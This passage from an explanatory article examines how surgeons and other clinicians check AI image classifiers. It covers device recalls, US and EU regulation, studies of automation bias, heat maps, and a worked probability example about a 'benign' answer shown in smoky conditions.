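Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because they mean a company or regulator found something to correct. The same investigation cites researchers who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% happened within a year of the device's authorisation, which the researchers put at about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a recall may involve only a software correction or a new warning, and the count covers every kind of fault, so it does not show how many devices misclassified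 images.

### What US and European rules require

US regulations (21 CFR Part 803) require a hospital to report within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the device's maker, and normally report serious injuries to the maker. They do not have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, so there may be no report if software names the wrong implant and the surgeon notices in time. Makers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

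Under 21 CFR Part 807, the maker of a device cleared through premarket notification must notify the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. If the plan covers retraining on images from a new camera, for example, the maker can retrain the software without another submission. A hospital should therefore ask whether its software has such a plan and how the maker will announce each update.

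US rules on disclosure are less specific to AI. Makers must supply directions and warnings. In January 2025 the FDA issued non-binding draft guidance recommending that they also describe the AI, its data and its performance. The FDA can order makers to monitor certain higher-risk devices after they go on sale, but there is no general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy at each hospital that uses it. According to Tuoi Tre News, most AI devices reach the US market without having to be tested on patients, because makers can cite similar devices that the FDA has already authorised.

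The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already applies to this software. It requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life, and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. If the software needed outside certification, the maker must also get the certifying body's approval for changes that could affect its safety or performance.

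The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Makers must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it, and must monitor its performance after sale. Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. They must also ensure that the input images suit the system's purpose, as far as they control those images. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the maker.

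Most of these duties do not apply yet. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the other high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, it set the date at 2 December 2027. In the meantime, a hospital can ask for the same information in its purchase contract, along with notice of every update and the right to go back to the previous version.

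## Checking an AI suggestion during the operation

A hospital's own tests can measure how often a classifier is wrong, but they can't show whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Hospitals generally rely on surgeons to notice errors during an operation, but an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026 suggests that surgeons often miss them.

Morais, Filicori and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that suggested where to cut. According to STITCHES, a surgical newsletter, the overlays were mock-ups, not the output of real software. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%), as mentioned earlier, and 76.9% of the correct ones. They made the right choice 65.4% of the time. These percentages fit the following counts.

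| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong suggestion | 43 | 28 | 71 |

Accepting every suggestion would have been right in 160 of the 231 cases (69%), slightly better than the surgeons did. The suggestions they accepted were correct 74% of the time, only five percentage points more than for all suggestions shown. The surgeons stopped 28 wrong incisions but also rejected 37 correct suggestions, which may be worthwhile if a rejection only means taking another look.

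Nineteen surgeons judging 20 frames each could have made 380 decisions, so the counts cover only part of the two-phase experiment. The STITCHES summary doesn't include results by experience level or a measure of how wrong the bad suggestions were. That measure matters because a line a few millimetres from the ideal is a much smaller mistake than one across the bile duct.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. It may not explain all 43 errors, since some surgeons might have chosen the same incision unaided.

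The still frames and mock overlays also limit the result. A surgeon looking at a photograph cannot move the camera, pull the tissue aside or wait for the smoke to clear, so surgeons might catch more errors in a real operation. But real software tends to fail when the view is poor, which also makes its errors harder for the surgeon to see, and a real operation leaves less time to think. A trial listed by Syfrah would come closer to practice by showing surgeons live overlays during gallbladder removal, green where cutting is safe and red where it is not, and letting them switch the overlays off. Evidence from routine use will take longer, because few surgeons yet use such guidance routinely (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026, *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*).

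### Wrong advice about medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

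| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each drop is measured from radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions, not their accuracy unaided, so part of it is the loss of useful help. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, and something similar could happen in a hospital, where surgeons may come to trust the software on familiar cases before using it on an unfamiliar one.

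*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, 7%, among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall. The study counted automation bias only when a wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgement, whereas Morais and colleagues' 60.6% includes every wrong suggestion the surgeons accepted, even any they would have agreed with anyway. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar result of 6% for an earlier diagnostic program.

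Accepting a wrong answer is an error of commission. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes it from an error of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the computer gave no prompt. For example, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes clinicians who took the absence of marks on an ambiguous mammogram as reassurance and did not call the patient back. A wrong "benign" during surgery could likewise give the surgeon a reason not to take a sample.

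Clinicians also accept wrong answers from computers when treating patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Whether to judge before seeing the answer

The evidence that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy is weak, though it is an obvious precaution if people drift towards that answer. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) reports on a study in which 70 doctors worked through written cases. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it after forming their own, and 75% with conventional sources alone. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, but it does not favour judging first.

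That study measured average performance with a generally helpful AI, but judging first is a precaution for cases in which the AI is wrong. Even if it does not improve accuracy, judging first gives the surgeon an opinion to compare with the software's. A surgeon who sees "benign" first may never form a separate opinion, while one who has already called the growth suspicious will notice the disagreement and can ask why.

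A surgeon's own opinion is not always a reliable check on the AI. On the ambiguous rectal polyps described earlier, surgeons judging by eye were right just 49% of the time. When surgeons disagree with the AI, they should therefore get more evidence without assuming that either is right.

Regular use of AI might also weaken the surgeon's own judgement. Life describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers could not establish that AI caused the decline, and a Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no significant change. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing trainees by removing the guidance to see whether they can still perform.

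### Confidence scores, heat maps and training

A confidence score could help if surgeons trusted high scores more than low ones and the scores were well calibrated. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists displaying uncertainty among possible remedies for automation bias. But none of the experiments above compared surgeons who saw a score with surgeons who did not. A score can also be misleading when an image differs from the training images. In the softmax example, the model gave a hip stem absent from training the same 93.6% score as a familiar one. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. The display could round the probability without depriving the surgeon of useful information.

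A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses the network's feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. For a chosen category, such as "benign", the value at each place is

heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the strengths of the n patterns at that place. Each α is the average amount by which the category's score rises when that pattern gets slightly stronger. A bright patch over a growth therefore means that patterns found there raised the score for "benign". It does not mean that they are good evidence of a benign growth, and smoke over the growth could produce some of them.

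AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a direct test of heat maps in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. The report's main conclusion is that AI can mislead radiologists and make the error more persuasive. The experiment had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so it cannot measure the effect precisely, but it gives no reason to treat heat maps as a safeguard. Life also mentions a study of 111 junior medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the students' confidence did not reliably indicate that they were right.

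Training has not solved the problem either. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes an experiment in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT, after 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half the physicians received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports accuracy of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without deliberate errors, its accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

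AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. Its experiment shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but all 44 participants had the training, so it cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The suggestions were also fluent text, which may persuade people differently from a coloured outline.

The evidence on experience conflicts. More experienced radiologists and pathologists relied less on the AI, but LaPresse reports that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the chatbot's errors. Overlays could also distract experts. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of operations and noted when they thought an injury had occurred. In a subgroup analysis of one video, surgeons with a Japanese certificate in keyhole surgery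 recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with an AI overlay and 84.6% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper calls the idea of distraction speculative.

### A checking sequence

The steps below combine these findings with ordinary surgical caution. No experiment described here tested the whole sequence, and several steps are based on professional judgement.

| Step | Basis |
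|---|---|
| 1. Form a judgement before looking at the software's answer | Mixed experimental evidence |
| 2. Confirm that the patient, procedure and view are within the intended use | Professional judgement; experiments show that software fails outside it |
| 3. Inspect the image for smoke, blur, blood, glare and poor light | Professional judgement; experiments show that these lower accuracy |
| 4. Improve the view and record a new image | Indirect experimental evidence |
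| 5. Seek evidence that does not share the image's weakness | Professional judgement, supported by probability theory |
| 6. Weigh the harm of each possible error | Professional judgement |
| 7. If still unsure, take the safer, reversible step | Professional judgement |
| 8. Record any disagreement and the final diagnosis | Professional judgement |

The evidence for the fourth step comes from thyroid ultrasound. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with live AI. Depending on the operator, the software was right about as few as two of the five patients (40%) or as many as all five. Since the patients were the same, the difference must have come from how the operators made the images, for instance the angle and pressure of the probe. Seeing the software's answer did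 not improve the operators' decisions about whom to biopsy, which were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.2% after.

The fifth step depends on the kind of mistake the surgeon suspects. Clearing the smoke helps if smoke caused the error, but not if the network was not trained on that tumour type, because the same network will classify the clearer image. A pathologist's examination avoids both problems. For an implant, so does the record of the first operation. Fitting a trial part is less reliable, because a part from the wrong manufacturer may also fit.

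Comparing an AI's answer with outside evidence can also reveal that it only sounds right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to difficult heart surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable.

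The seventh step may be harder than it sounds, because it requires admitting uncertainty while a confident answer is on the screen. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was available, hardly anyone declined. Participants who had it were right about a third as often as those without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline more often, but still far less often than without AI. The participants were not surgeons and were answering general questions rather than making decisions during an operation, but surgeons may be affected too.

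### A "benign" answer in smoke

Suppose a surgeon is about to remove a patient's stomach because of cancer and notices a small pale growth on the lining of the abdomen. Smoke from a hot instrument has just filled the view, and the light is poor. The classifier labels the growth "benign, 92%". If the growth is actually a metastasis, removing the stomach is unlikely to cure the patient, and the surgeon would usually stop and refer the patient for drug treatment.

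The surgeon had already judged the growth suspicious, with perhaps a 30% chance of cancer. Staff had confirmed before the operation that the software is meant for growths like this one. But the image fails the third step.

The effect of the poor image can be worked out with some invented figures. In a clear view, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. In smoke, the haze hides the features that make cancers look malignant, so it answers "benign" more often, and sensitivity falls to 50% while specificity rises to 85%. If p is the chance of cancer beforehand, the chance after a "benign" answer is

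p(1 − sensitivity) / [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

This is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or 5%, in a clear view and 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.595), or 20%, in smoke. The answer in smoke barely reassures the surgeon, even though the screen shows 92%.

It is tempting to keep the camera still and see whether the software changes its mind. At 25 frames a second, it would classify ten frames in less than half a second, and all ten might come out benign. If the errors in those frames were unrelated, the chance of cancer would fall to about 0.2%:

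0.3 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.3 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.85¹⁰) = 0.002

But the frames show the same growth through the same smoke, from the same angle and in the same light. If the smoke hides the cancer in one frame, it probably hides it in the next nine. If an error on one frame always means the same error on the others, ten "benign" answers provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of cancer stays at 20%. Resubmitting one stored frame adds no evidence, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same answer.

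The surgeon therefore stops using the hot instrument, clears the smoke, cleans the lens, turns up the light and looks at the growth from two angles. If the software again classifies the growth as benign, the chance of cancer is about 5%, based on the figure for a clear view.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the harm of each error. Taking a sample for a frozen section costs 20 to 30 minutes and carries a small risk of bleeding. Missing a metastasis could mean removing the patient's stomach for little benefit. If the surgeon considers the second error 50 times as bad as the first, sampling is the better choice whenever

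50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The surgeon should take the sample whether the software's answer came from the smoky view or the clear one.

So in this case, an answer of "benign" from the software could not have changed the decision. The software might still be useful if there were a dozen growths and time to sample only three, provided the surgeon also sampled any that looked suspicious by eye. Smoke can affect the biopsy too, since a surgeon who can't see clearly may miss the growth and take healthy tissue instead.

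If the frozen section shows cancer, the surgeon stops. If it does not, but the growth still looks wrong, the surgeon can take another sample or close the abdomen and wait for permanent pathology. Waiting may mean a second anaesthetic for the patient, but the surgeon can still remove the stomach later. The surgeon or an assistant then records both opinions, the state of the view and the diagnosis.

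*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision. With all three, a hospital can count how often surgeons corrected a wrong judgement after seeing the AI's result and how often they abandoned a correct one, which the final decision alone would not show.

### When there is little time

*Ethical Problems When Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance During Surgery* (2023) gives a benign-or-malignant answer as an example of advice that a surgeon has little time to evaluate. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds that heavy workload, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely. Surgeons also make errors under pressure without AI. According to OR Manager's *Surgeon biases and mental shortcuts risk patient safety* (2025), a review of 21 studies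 found 38 biases and mental shortcuts among surgeons in the operating room, some of which arose when they had to decide quickly.

Aubreville's experiment gives a more precise picture. Time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The study modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the AI's:

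final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The experiment found that w, the weight given to the AI's estimate, rose under time pressure. To illustrate with invented values, suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If w is 0.3, the final estimate is 39%. If time pressure raises w to 0.5, the final estimate is 45%.

Before the operation, surgical teams can confirm the classifier's intended use and agree what they will do after each possible answer, including no answer. In the stomach case, if the rule were to biopsy every suspicious growth, the surgeon would not have to decide whether to trust the classifier's percentage. During the operation, inspecting the image takes seconds, and clearing smoke usually takes less time than a frozen section. In an emergency such as heavy bleeding, the surgeon should ignore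 the classifier and treat the patient.

### Who is responsible for the decision

Surgeons are expected to make the final decision. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, reports broad support for this but notes that it is unresolved whether the surgeon or the manufacturer is legally liable when a system fails. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns against passively accepting a wrong recommendation. A surgeon who overrules a correct one could also be criticized, which is another reason to write down why they overruled it.

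It is reasonable for the surgeon to decide, because only the surgeon can examine the tissue, take a sample or stop. Relying on the surgeon as the main protection against software errors is much less reasonable. If surgeons accept three in five wrong suggestions when they have nothing else to do, telling them to be careful will not make the software safe. The hospital chose the system and is responsible for testing it on local images, and the maker is responsible for stating where it fails.

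Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, the researchers behind LaPresse's account, want hospitals to change their procedures instead of adding more training. They propose independent audits, stress tests before use and compulsory review of high-risk decisions. Compulsory review would suit a decision such as whether to remove a stomach, but would be impractical for an outline that changes 25 times a second.

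An injured patient may find it hard to prove whether the surgeon, the hospital or the software's maker was at fault. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that AI strengthens the case for paying such patients without that proof. This would help patients sooner, but someone would still need to investigate the error, because other operating rooms may be using the same software.
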